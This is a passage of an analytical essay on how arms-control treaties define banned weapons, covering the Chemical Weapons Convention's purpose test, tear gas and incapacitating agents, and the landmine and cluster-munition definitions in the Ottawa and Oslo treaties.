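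Each government must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it. It must also declare civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and large plants that make other organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the civilian plants and watch the destruction of the weapons. If a government suspects another of cheating, it can ask for clarification or request a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse.

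Thiodiglycol shows how the purpose rule and the schedules fit together. Printers and textile firms use it as a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is also a direct precursor of mustard gas, so the Convention lists it in Schedule 2. A plant must be declared if it makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year, and is open to routine inspection above ten tonnes.

Suppose that Northland, from the invented rocket pact, has joined the Convention. An ink factory there that uses 600 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year has nothing to declare. Another uses 8 tonnes and files a declaration. A third uses 40 tonnes, so inspectors can come and compare its purchases with its output of ink. None of these factories has a chemical weapon. But if an army officer buys 600 kilograms to make mustard gas, that thiodiglycol is a chemical weapon, although the amount is below every threshold. And if the largest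 factory makes only enough ink to use up 10 of its 40 tonnes, its owners have to explain the other 30. Without a good explanation, the quantity is evidence against them, even if they have never mentioned mustard gas.

Chlorine is a harder case because it is in no schedule, and the rule for large plants making unscheduled chemicals covers only organic ones. A waterworks may keep 20 tonnes of chlorine to disinfect a city's drinking water. If soldiers take one cylinder from that store and drop it on a village, the cylinder is a chemical weapon. Quantity is almost useless as evidence because an attack needs far less chlorine than a waterworks normally holds.

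### Chlorine in Syria

The Convention prohibited the chlorine attacks in Syria even though chlorine is not on its schedules. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Reports of chlorine attacks began the following spring. Later in 2014, an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that chlorine had been used repeatedly against villages in northern Syria. In March 2015, the UN Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon there, and Syria's ally Russia voted for the resolution.

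Assigning blame took longer because the fact-finding mission had no mandate to name the attackers. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW had that mandate and blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year the Convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the OPCW itself. The Convention allows decisions on matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. The new OPCW team attributed further attacks to the Syrian air force, including one at Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights.

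The Convention's text does not explicitly provide for these teams. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out that they arose from needs the negotiators had not considered. Syria and Russia rejected the findings and denied that Syrian forces had made the attacks, but neither claimed that chlorine was a lawful weapon. The definition therefore worked for chlorine, which is not on any schedule. But it did not protect the villagers from the attacks, which went on for at least four years.

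### Adding the Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and accused Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical in April. On 30 June a woman in nearby Amesbury fell ill from the same poison, and died in July.

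Britain could call the attack a breach even though the chemical was not in any schedule. Listing it would require governments to declare any work on Novichoks, allow inspectors to check those declarations, and give the OPCW's laboratories reference data for recognising the agents. The schedules had not changed since the Convention entered into force in 1997.

An ordinary amendment fails if a single party votes against it. Article XV has a shorter procedure for technical changes to the annexes. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who evaluates it, and the 41-state Executive Council then makes a recommendation. The recommendation takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide the matter at their next conference.

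The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, and Russia submitted its own, covering five groups of chemicals, on 30 November. On 14 January 2019 the Council recommended the three states' proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian proposal, mainly because OPCW staff had found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the conference.

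Russia then dropped the disputed group and, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, agreed to the three states' proposal once they had accepted its other additions. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process took about 20 months from the first proposal, during a bitter quarrel between the main parties. That is fairly quick for a treaty, but it would be much too slow if the list alone determined what was illegal.

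The new entries were also very broad. The three states described two families of molecules, which Kelle estimates have about 300 billion possible members, not counting ring-shaped variants. Russia complained that some of them might not be very toxic. Yet in August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was still not on the list. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries without belonging to either. Kelle concludes that no list will be complete, and asks the parties to reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

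### Whether anyone can inspect an intention

If two factories hold identical drums of a chemical and only one plans to use it as a weapon, inspecting the drums will not show which one. Critics can therefore object that the Convention's ban depends on intent, which nobody can observe.

The types and quantities condition was partly an answer to this. Bernauer reports that negotiators in the 1970s already regarded quantity as a sign of purpose, because intentions are hard to judge directly. The condition works well against armies. In 1987 the Soviet Union declared about 50,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and outsiders estimated the American stock at about 30,000. Testing masks could not explain stocks that large, and an army that wants to use them also needs filled shells, depots and training, which inspectors can look for. In July 2023, under OPCW supervision, the United States destroyed the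 last of the stockpiles that parties had declared.

The condition is much less useful against a poisoner, who needs only a tiny amount and whose intention usually becomes evident only after someone has been poisoned. Even then, other governments have to be willing to pursue the case. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their questions. The next month 55 states repeated the request but did not demand a challenge inspection. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have proved who was responsible, and thinks it would have divided the parties further.

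With a closed list of banned chemicals, officials would not have had to judge intention, but chlorine attacks and unlisted nerve agents would have fallen outside the ban. In both Syria and Salisbury, the argument was about who carried out the attacks, a question that laboratories and investigators can at least work on.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a purpose test can fail without a list or inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme while bound by it, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. When anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant and Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but the treaty gave other governments no right to inspect the site. Inspectors might have missed the programme anyway, since a small culture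 of bacteria is easier to hide than thousands of tonnes of nerve agent.

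## The terms the Chemical Weapons Convention left undefined

Tear gas is a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it temporarily incapacitates people. Police in most countries use it, and the negotiators did not intend to stop them. They needed an exception that would let police fire tear gas at rioters without letting armies fire it into trenches. Their wording settles those two cases but leaves many others open.

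### Tear gas in the text

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines "riot control agent" but not "method of warfare" or "law enforcement". Under Article II(7), a riot control agent is an unscheduled chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, a common tear gas, is the standard example. Article I(5) prohibits parties from using these agents "as a method of warfare", while Article II(9)(d) permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

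"Method of warfare" is a vague term. An infantry attack behind a cloud of tear gas is clearly a method of warfare, and using tear gas to break up a fight in a prisoner-of-war camp probably isn't. But suppose a pilot crashes behind enemy lines, armed villagers surround the wreck, and a rescue helicopter drops tear gas on the villagers. One lawyer may call that a method of warfare because it disables armed people in a war, and another may call it a rescue.

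"Law enforcement" is also ambiguous. It may mean only domestic policing, or it may include soldiers keeping order abroad. It may allow only tear gas and similar chemicals, or any chemical that helps police overpower someone. Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994) asked in *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, an editorial in their journal on the treaty: "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?"

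### The bargain of June 1992

Armies had often used tear gas in war, including in Ethiopia, China and Vietnam. An earlier editorial in the same journal, *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), pointed out that they had used it mainly to make ordinary firepower more effective, and that its use had preceded every significant outbreak of lethal chemical warfare since the First World War. Soldiers in a gas cloud cannot easily tell which gas it is, so they may retaliate with a deadlier one.

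Most governments that took a position held that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned tear gas in war. The United States and Australia disagreed. Under an American draft treaty of 1984, non-lethal chemicals that a state used for domestic policing did not count as chemical weapons, and Australia proposed a similar exemption in March 1992. Because the exemption applied to these chemicals however they were used, armies could have used them freely in battle.

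American policy was stricter than the American draft. President Ford's Executive Order 11850 of 1975 renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except for defensive purposes that save lives. Its examples of permitted use included controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing downed aircrews, and stopping attackers who use civilians as a screen. In practice, the dispute therefore concerned a few situations, some of which might not count as warfare.

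The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so either side could block the text. The committee's chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, set out the result in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). For years the delegates had left the question in footnotes and bracketed text. They came near consensus only in the last week, largely on the basis of a paper that twelve delegations had submitted on 4 June. Von Wagner worried that police irritants might develop into a new generation of "non-lethal" weapons that nobody could reliably distinguish from actual chemical weapons.

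The package banned riot control agents as a method of warfare and required governments to declare which ones they hold. Some delegations had resisted any declaration, while others had wanted toxicity data and details of the munitions. Governments have to give only each agent's name, structural formula and registry number, and need not report how many grenades they own.

The Convention addresses herbicides, which American forces had sprayed over Vietnam, in its preamble. The parties recognise a prohibition of the use of herbicides as a method of warfare, "embodied in the pertinent agreements and relevant principles of international law", but do not name the agreements. A government could therefore read the preamble as confirming its own view of existing law, whether it thought that law banned their use in war or banned very little.

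Von Wagner explained that "riot control agent" needed a definition because Article II defined all the important terms in Article I. By the same logic, "method of warfare", which appears in the same sentence, needed one too. But any definition would have settled whether troops could use tear gas to rescue a downed pilot. Without one, American diplomats could tell Washington that rescuing a pilot was not a method of warfare, so Ford's order survived. Their opponents could report that they had banned tear gas in war and that no army could lawfully repeat what the Americans had done in Vietnam.

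The change to "law enforcement" attracted less attention. Von Wagner's first version allowed "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". The 22 June version, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), has "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", so "domestic" no longer limits law enforcement. His commentary on Articles I and II does not mention the change.

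Meselson and Perry Robinson wrote that some states, by no means a majority, sought this wording to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond ordinary policing, and that one state also needed to protect its practice of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. They did not name that state, but the US Code now lists "imposition of capital punishment" among the law enforcement purposes that the Convention permits. They blamed the result on the August 1992 deadline, which they thought had left no time to get anything better. That is only partly convincing, because the final wording was on paper by 22 June and the draft of 10 August kept it, so the delegates had seven weeks to restore the adjective. More likely, nobody wanted to reopen a bargain that had taken so long to strike.

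### The American reading of "method of warfare"

In 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that Article I(5) prohibited using tear gas wherever fighters and civilians were mixed together, even to rescue aircrews. Several senators objected. When the Senate consented to ratification in 1997, it required the president to certify that the Convention did not restrict American use of riot control agents in certain peacekeeping and other operations, even against combatants. It also barred the president from taking any measure to "alter or eliminate" Executive Order 11850, in a condition that Arms Control Law's *'Tear-gas'* (2020) reproduces.

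Here the Senate overruled a president who had accepted the stricter reading, whereas with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty it had held a president to the stricter reading. In both cases the senators defended what they believed they had been promised, which suggests that a domestic text like Ford's order can settle an open treaty term for one party, whatever the other parties think.

Four months after the Convention took effect, American peacekeepers used tear gas against a crowd in the Bosnian town of Brčko, which made some other parties to the treaty uneasy. In 2003 the United States authorized its forces to use riot control agents in Iraq, and critics warned that doing so could violate the treaty. But the exceptions are narrow, and the parties have mostly not pursued the disagreement.

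### Whether police may use something stronger

The disagreement over "law enforcement" is more dangerous because it involves more dangerous chemicals. Incapacitating chemicals, such as strong anaesthetics, fall between tear gas and nerve agents. They act on the brain and can put a person to sleep or stop them breathing.

On the broad reading, police may use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents. The Convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" makes riot control one example of law enforcement, so there must be others. The Convention explicitly bars only Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, from law enforcement, and it would hardly need that bar if police could use only riot control agents. The opposing view is also hard to reconcile with executions by lethal injection, because the drugs used are not riot control agents.

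On the narrow reading, police may use only riot control agents. The best argument for this reading is the duty to declare. A government must disclose the structural formula of its tear gas, but it need not disclose even the names of any stronger chemicals it holds for other police work. It would be strange for the drafters to require openness about the mild chemicals and permit secrecy about the dangerous ones. However, drafters who are short of time and patience do write inconsistent rules, and some of these drafters wanted governments to have more latitude.

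The treaty's text supports a middle position better than either of these. The general purpose criterion requires types and quantities that fit the permitted purpose, and this applies to police as well as to factories. A sedative that might be allowed in a dart gun would be prohibited in a mortar shell. Meselson and Perry Robinson gave the example of artillery rounds filled with CS, whose owner could avoid declaring and destroying them only by maintaining that they were for law enforcement, even though police forces do not normally own howitzers. This position is still vague, because there is no agreement on how dangerous a chemical must be before it no longer fits police work.

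### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 about forty armed Chechens carrying explosives took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russia end its war in Chechnya. After two and a half days Russian special forces pumped an aerosol into the building, waited for it to work, stormed in and shot the hostage-takers dead. The operation left 129 hostages dead, nearly all from the gas and the chaotic rescue that followed.

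Officials had not told the doctors outside what the gas was. Days later the health minister said it was a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that surgeons use as an anaesthetic. British government chemists later tested survivors' clothing and urine and identified two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil. Carfentanil is strong enough that vets use it to sedate elephants. Neither drug is on the Convention's schedules.

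The operation was lawful on the broad reading, because Russian forces were freeing hostages in the Russian capital, which is clearly law enforcement, and they used no Schedule 1 chemical. On the narrow reading it was a breach, because the drug killed about one in seven of the hostages, so its effects did not disappear soon after exposure.

The answer is less certain under the middle position. Russia could argue that the hostage-takers might have blown up the whole theatre, and that losing 129 people was better than losing 800. Critics could reply that an agent has to suit its purpose under the conditions in which police would use it, in this case a crowded hall where nobody can control the dose. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a human rights treaty and not the Chemical Weapons Convention, accepted the decision to use the gas but held that Russia had violated the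 right to life by planning the rescue badly.

The hostage-takers belonged to one side of a war, so the raid could also count as an episode of that war. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* describes the concern that the lines between law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict will blur. Both of the Convention's undefined terms affect where those lines fall, so a government that fights rebels on its own soil can present almost any operation against them as policing.

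The parties did not resolve any of this at the time. As late as 2018, no OPCW policymaking body had addressed the scope of "law enforcement". At one review conference, delegates informally agreed on wording about incapacitating chemicals, but the American delegation then raised legal issues and asked Washington for guidance. Williams reported for the news site SciDev.Net that the guidance did not arrive in time. For lack of consensus, the final document omitted the wording.

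### The decision of December 2021

The parties addressed this ambiguity on 1 December 2021, nineteen years after the Moscow theatre siege, by adopting the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Its main paragraph records their understanding that using such chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A munition designed to release them in that way is therefore a chemical weapon.

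The decision follows the conclusion of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board that these chemicals do not meet the definition of a riot control agent and can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police want it to work fast. In a theatre, a spectator under a vent may breathe several times the dose of one in the back row, and a dose that incapacitates an armed man in seconds may stop a child's breathing.

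The parties made a narrow decision. They did not define law enforcement, and they expressly left other permitted uses alone, so hospitals can still use anaesthetics. The decision does not cover injections, including lethal ones, or disabling chemicals that do not act on the nervous system. The parties also tied the understanding to the current state of science and asked the Board to keep reviewing it.

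The vote was 85 to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, which carried a US State Department statement. The United States, Australia and Switzerland sponsored the text with 49 other countries. A similar text had once failed for lack of instructions from the US government, which now helped lead the effort. The State Department also said that some countries were using the law enforcement exemption to conceal offensive work on these chemicals.

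Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that it ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned, TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them useful in farming and medicine. This is the old argument for a closed list, and it is weak here because the decision bans one way of using the chemicals and does not restrict these uses.

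His other complaint is stronger. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement on a treaty's meaning carries special weight when it is an agreement among the parties, and ten of them voted no. The conference had the power to decide the matter by a two-thirds vote, but Russia, the only country known to have done what the decision forbids, can still argue that a majority cannot change what Russia agreed to in 1993. Still, the decision makes it much harder for any other government to say that the question is open.

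### Tear gas in the war in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has accused Russian troops of dropping tear gas on its positions. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that drones deliver tear gas grenades to force soldiers out of their shelters. In 2024 the United States made the same accusation and added that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Chloropicrin is in Schedule 3, so it cannot be a riot control agent under Article II(7). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

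OPCW staff have reported three times, each time at Ukraine's request. In November 2024 they confirmed CS in samples from an attack on 20 September near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. In February 2025 they reported on three more incidents nearby, from October 2024, and they issued a third report in June 2025. The laboratories found CS or its residue in grenade fragments, soil and vegetation, and on parts of a drone.

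None of the three reports identified who had used the gas. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the staff explaining that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". They had to establish whether the grenades had been on the front line.

Ukraine therefore investigated the Illinka attack itself, with help from the OPCW, which circulated the 79-page report to its 193 members in November 2026. Investigators had found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), this is the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care. The OPCW has tested samples from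 only a few of the incidents.

The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). On 25 November, while the parties were meeting in The Hague, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents. They demanded that the next steps include "the identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW" (Fenbert 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). The OPCW team that named the attackers in Syria has a mandate for Syria only, so the parties would have to choose another way to identify those responsible.

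If Ukraine's account is right, these attacks clearly breach Article I(5), even though the treaty does not define "method of warfare". Using gas to drive soldiers out of a trench so that others can shoot them is a method of warfare under any reading, and Ford's order would not allow it either. Russia disputes the facts, as Syria did over chlorine, but has not argued that the attacks were law enforcement or that "method of warfare" is unclear.

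### Whether the gaps were worth it

Defenders of the 1992 text can argue that countries would not have agreed on the treaty without the gaps. For "method of warfare" they are probably right. The United States had one of the two largest chemical arsenals, could block the text, and had defended its position on tear gas for two decades. Pressing for a definition risked the whole Convention, and with it the destruction of the American stockpile. Leaving the term undefined led to a disagreement about using tear gas in cases involving pilots, prisoners and human shields, which has so far done little damage.

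The defence is weaker for "law enforcement". One state executed prisoners with chemicals and needed an exception for that. The delegates could have written an explicit exception for executions, which would have been embarrassing but narrow. Restoring the word "domestic" would have kept soldiers abroad out of the law enforcement exception, but it would not have excluded the Moscow siege, which was a domestic operation. To cover that case, the drafters needed a rule on which chemicals police may use, or at least a duty to declare all of them. With a declaration, the doctors might also have known which chemical they were treating.

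Critics say the treaty's silence encouraged abuse. The most serious evidence for this is the State Department's allegation of hidden weapons work, though the department named no country and offered no proof. The siege is weaker evidence, because Russian commanders facing a bomb in a hall with 800 hostages would quite possibly have used the gas whatever the treaty said. If Ukraine's findings are correct, Russian troops have since broken a much clearer rule thousands of times.

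The silence more clearly made it hard for others to object. After Moscow, governments could regret the deaths, but they had no agreed rule to cite against Russia, and for years they did not try to write one. After Illinka, 34 of them could cite a sentence in Article I. Sympathy explains part of the difference, since in 2002 Russia was rescuing its citizens from terrorists and in 2024 it was invading its neighbour. But accusing a government of breaking a rule is also much easier when everyone agrees on what the rule forbids.

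## Landmines and cluster munitions: definition by design and by numbers

Landmines and cluster munitions have no civilian use, so the delegates who drafted the Ottawa and Oslo treaties could define each weapon by its features and ignore its owner's intentions. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 defines a mine by how it is designed to explode. The Oslo treaty of 2008 defines a cluster munition by its design and by the number and weight of its bomblets.

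### From "primarily designed" to "designed"

In May 1996 the CCW's parties amended its protocol on mines, which restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them. The amended protocol defined these as mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches them or comes near. Maslen and Herby, who were both in the ICRC's delegation, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the ICRC feared armies would abuse the word "primarily". If either a person or a jeep could set off a mine, its owner could say it was designed primarily for jeeps, and other governments would struggle to prove otherwise.

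The word "primarily" was meant only to keep anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices out of the definition. Armies often fit these mines with such a device, a second fuse that sets the mine off if an enemy soldier tries to lift it. The mine can then explode through contact with a person, so a strict definition might treat many anti-vehicle mines as anti-personnel mines. When the parties adopted the protocol, Germany and more than 20 other delegations said in an interpretive statement that this was the word's purpose. Austria filed the same understanding in 1998, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank.

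Austria also wrote the first draft of the Ottawa treaty, late in 1996, and copied the protocol's definition with "primarily" included. At an expert meeting in Vienna the following February, governments divided about evenly over the word. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of campaign groups, pressed to remove it. Austria's second draft, in March 1997, replaced it with an explicit exception, under which fitting a vehicle mine with an anti-handling device does not by itself make it an anti-personnel mine.

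This is about the best repair a vague word can get. The drafters identified the mines that "primarily" was there to exempt, wrote an explicit exception for them and deleted the word, so the ban covered a mine designed to be set off by either a person or a vehicle. Sweden and the United Kingdom were uneasy because states that joined both treaties would have two definitions of the same weapon. But both the shorter definition and the exception survived the final talks in Oslo that September.

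### "Otherwise intentionally disturb"

The exception created a new loophole in the ban. A manufacturer could fit a vehicle mine with a fuse so sensitive that a farmer's footstep would set it off, and call the fuse an anti-handling device. The draft defined such a device as one that activates when somebody tries to "tamper with" the mine, but did not specify how much contact counts as tampering.

Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* includes a day-by-day account of how the Oslo delegates dealt with this, kept by Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL's delegation. On 3 September, the American delegates argued that their mines were less dangerous to civilians than the vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that the draft allowed. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not allow a vehicle mine that exploded from an innocent act. The next day the United Kingdom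 proposed wording that covered any attempt to "tamper with or otherwise disturb" the mine. This would have allowed a device to react to a hiker who accidentally kicked the mine, since the kick disturbed it. Norway therefore proposed adding "intentionally", and the United Kingdom accepted this a day later.

Under the final wording, a soldier who tries to lift the mine may set off a lawful anti-handling device. But if the mine explodes when a child trips over it, its fuse is not an anti-handling device under the treaty, so the exception does not cover the mine. On 8 September, Australia asked the full conference to recognise a clear consensus that the treaty prohibits vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, and nobody objected.

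Goose was a campaigner with a stake in this interpretation. Maslen and Herby support his account of the word's purpose but are more cautious about how many delegations shared it, writing that "a number of States" invoked the doctrine of the innocent act.

### Why the United States left the Oslo talks

The United States joined the Ottawa Process only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened. As Leklem reported in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, officials wanted an exception for Korea and a new definition that would permit certain American anti-tank systems. These systems scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to keep enemy soldiers from clearing a path. The air-dropped Gator, for example, releases 72 anti-tank mines and 22 anti-personnel mines.

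American delegates could not keep the Gator under the new definition, so they tried to reclassify its smaller mines. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), they proposed that an anti-personnel mine should count as an anti-handling device if it was "near" an anti-tank mine. Other delegates asked what "near" meant, and one negotiator compared the proposal to painting the word "dog" on the side of a cow. "Near" is vague here in the same way as "near the border" in the invented rocket pact. An army could have placed one anti-tank mine in a field and surrounded it with hundreds of lawful anti-personnel mines.

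On 17 September, in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, President Clinton (1997) said he could not sign the treaty. He had wanted time to phase out the mines that protected American troops, including those in Korea, and permission to keep the mixed anti-tank systems. He complained that the treaty's explicit exception for anti-tank mines was "written in such a way that doesn't cover ours". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997) called the Gator's protective mines "anti-handling devices". It added that they self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and that only one of the 32,000 tested had missed its set time, by an hour.

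Clinton had a point about safety. A mine that destroys itself within 15 days is probably less dangerous to farmers than a European vehicle mine that has a sensitive fuse and stays in the ground for decades. The treaty would have banned those fuses too if every party had read "intentionally" as Norway did, but some parties later read it differently.

The proposed exception for Korea mattered at least as much as the definition. RFE/RL (1997) reported that the American delegation chief, Eric Newsom, announced he had found no support for allowing mines there for nine more years. Velin adds that the Americans wanted a right to withdraw if attacked. African states, about a third of the participants, wanted a ban without exceptions and could keep the American demands from winning a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew its proposals rather than force a vote it knew it would lose, and the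 conference adopted the treaty the next day.

The treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia or China, which was a serious drawback. But delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not have signed an unambiguous ban anyway. A looser definition might therefore have added only the United States, and it would have given every other party the same loophole.

### A tilt rod in long grass

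A tilt rod is a thin mast that screws into the top of a vehicle mine. When a tank drives over the mine, the hull pushes the mast over and the charge explodes under the tank. Someone walking through long grass can also push the mast over. The Yugoslav TMRP-6 can use a tilt rod and also has a pressure fuse. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005), Slovenia acknowledged possessing 8,228 TMRP-6 mines with both tilt-rod and pressure fuses.

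Whether the TMRP-6 is banned depends on what "designed" means. The word could refer to the engineers' intent, which was to destroy tanks, or to what the mine does, which is explode when anyone pushes the rod hard enough. Deleting "primarily" extended the ban to mines meant for both people and vehicles, but it doesn't settle this case, because the makers of a tilt-rod mine can say they never meant it for people at all.

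The exception for anti-handling devices does not help the mine's owner much. A tilt rod is the main fuse, and it is meant to detect a tank, not to protect the mine from being moved. Even if it counted as an anti-handling device, it would also react to people who did not mean to disturb the mine. However, the exception describes vehicle mines as designed to be detonated by a vehicle "as opposed to a person", and this contrast makes more sense if "designed" refers to the engineers' aim.

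Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters may use negotiating records to settle the meaning of a term that remains ambiguous after ordinary interpretation. Here the records support reading the treaty as banning the TMRP-6, because Australia stated that interpretation to the whole conference and nobody disagreed. But silence is weaker evidence than agreement, and some governments later acted as if they had never agreed.

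Landmine Monitor (2006) sorted states by their public statements. It listed 24, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Norway, that treated any mine as anti-personnel if a person could set it off unintentionally. Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom held that the treaty did not apply to vehicle mines, whatever their fuses. The treaty had about 150 parties at the time, so most were on neither list. The United Kingdom had accepted the word "intentionally" at Oslo, but under its later reading the word had almost no effect.

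States have applied the treaty just as unevenly. In a statement compiled by the ICRC (2005), Canada's army regards tilt-rod mines as anti-personnel mines and therefore banned. According to a later ICRC compilation (2006), Estonia told campaigners that nobody should use mines with tripwires, breakwires or tilt rods, while Croatia offered only to discuss the question. The Czech Republic considered its tilt-rod mines obsolete and planned to retire them within 15 years. Sweden acknowledged having tilt-rod mines but took no formal view on their legality. Austria, whose ambassador had chaired the working group on definitions, was on the list of 24, although it had produced at least two types of mine with tilt rods.

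A number could help with mines that explode under pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* recounts that experts at an ICRC seminar suggested a vehicle mine should require either at least 150 kilograms to set it off or pressure spread over a significant area. Canada supports the 150-kilogram figure. An 80-kilogram soldier with a 30-kilogram pack weighs 110 kilograms, well below that threshold. But runners hit the ground with two or three times their standing weight, so the same soldier sprinting might briefly exceed 200 kilograms, which is a good reason for the alternative test of area. No such number seems to work for tilt rods. A United Nations working paper for the CCW's expert group advised against tilt rods, tripwires and breakwires because designers did not seem able to stop people from setting them off by accident.

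The Ottawa treaty is deliberately vague about how many live mines parties may keep to train deminers, allowing "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Italy wanted a more specific limit, but the Oslo delegates could not agree on one. When they adopted the treaty, several states declared that one or two thousand mines should be enough, and no one contested this. Velin quotes an observer who said that Italy had elsewhere taken the phrase to mean 200,000.

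### Five conditions at once

The states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 relied much more on numbers. The Oslo treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that scatters explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or electronic effects, and those designed solely for air defence. The negotiators argued most about Article 2(2)(c), an exception for a few modern weapons.

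Some governments had wanted to judge weapons by their failure rate, the share of bomblets that land without exploding and can later kill civilians. Evidence against this approach came from the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuse. Armies had tested it and reported that about 1 per cent failed, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found that roughly 10 per cent had. A failure rate depends on the soil, the angle of fall, the age of the fuse and the honesty of the tester. Features such as the weight and number of bomblets are easier to check, because an inspector can read them off a drawing or weigh the parts.

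A munition must meet all five conditions of Article 2(2)(c) to qualify for the exception. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, destroy itself electronically if it fails to explode, and deactivate itself electronically if that fails too. The table applies these conditions to SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, and the CBU-105, an American bomb. Both release submunitions that use sensors to search for armoured vehicles.

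| Condition | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes (2) | No (40) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No |
| Each detects and engages a single target | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes, by the maker's account |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes, by the maker's account |

SMArt 155 passes, so Germany, a party to the treaty, could lawfully supply it to Ukraine. The CBU-105 fails, but it shows that a numerical rule still needs a clear unit to count. The bomb releases ten large canisters, each of which throws out four small warheads called skeets. The skeets are the submunitions, because under Article 2(3) a submunition works by detonating an explosive charge, and the canisters don't do this. If the canisters were counted instead, as the bomb's defenders might argue, the bomb would fall outside the general definition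 because each canister weighs more than 20 kilograms.

The five conditions can give odd results. A shell with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms each would pass if it had the right electronics, and one with ten submunitions of 15 kilograms would fail. The limit of ten is arbitrary, and a government that wanted a new weapon could design it to stay just below. This would be expensive because the weapon must meet all five conditions. The designer can't simply pack fewer cheap bomblets into a shell, since each one needs a sensor that can find a target.

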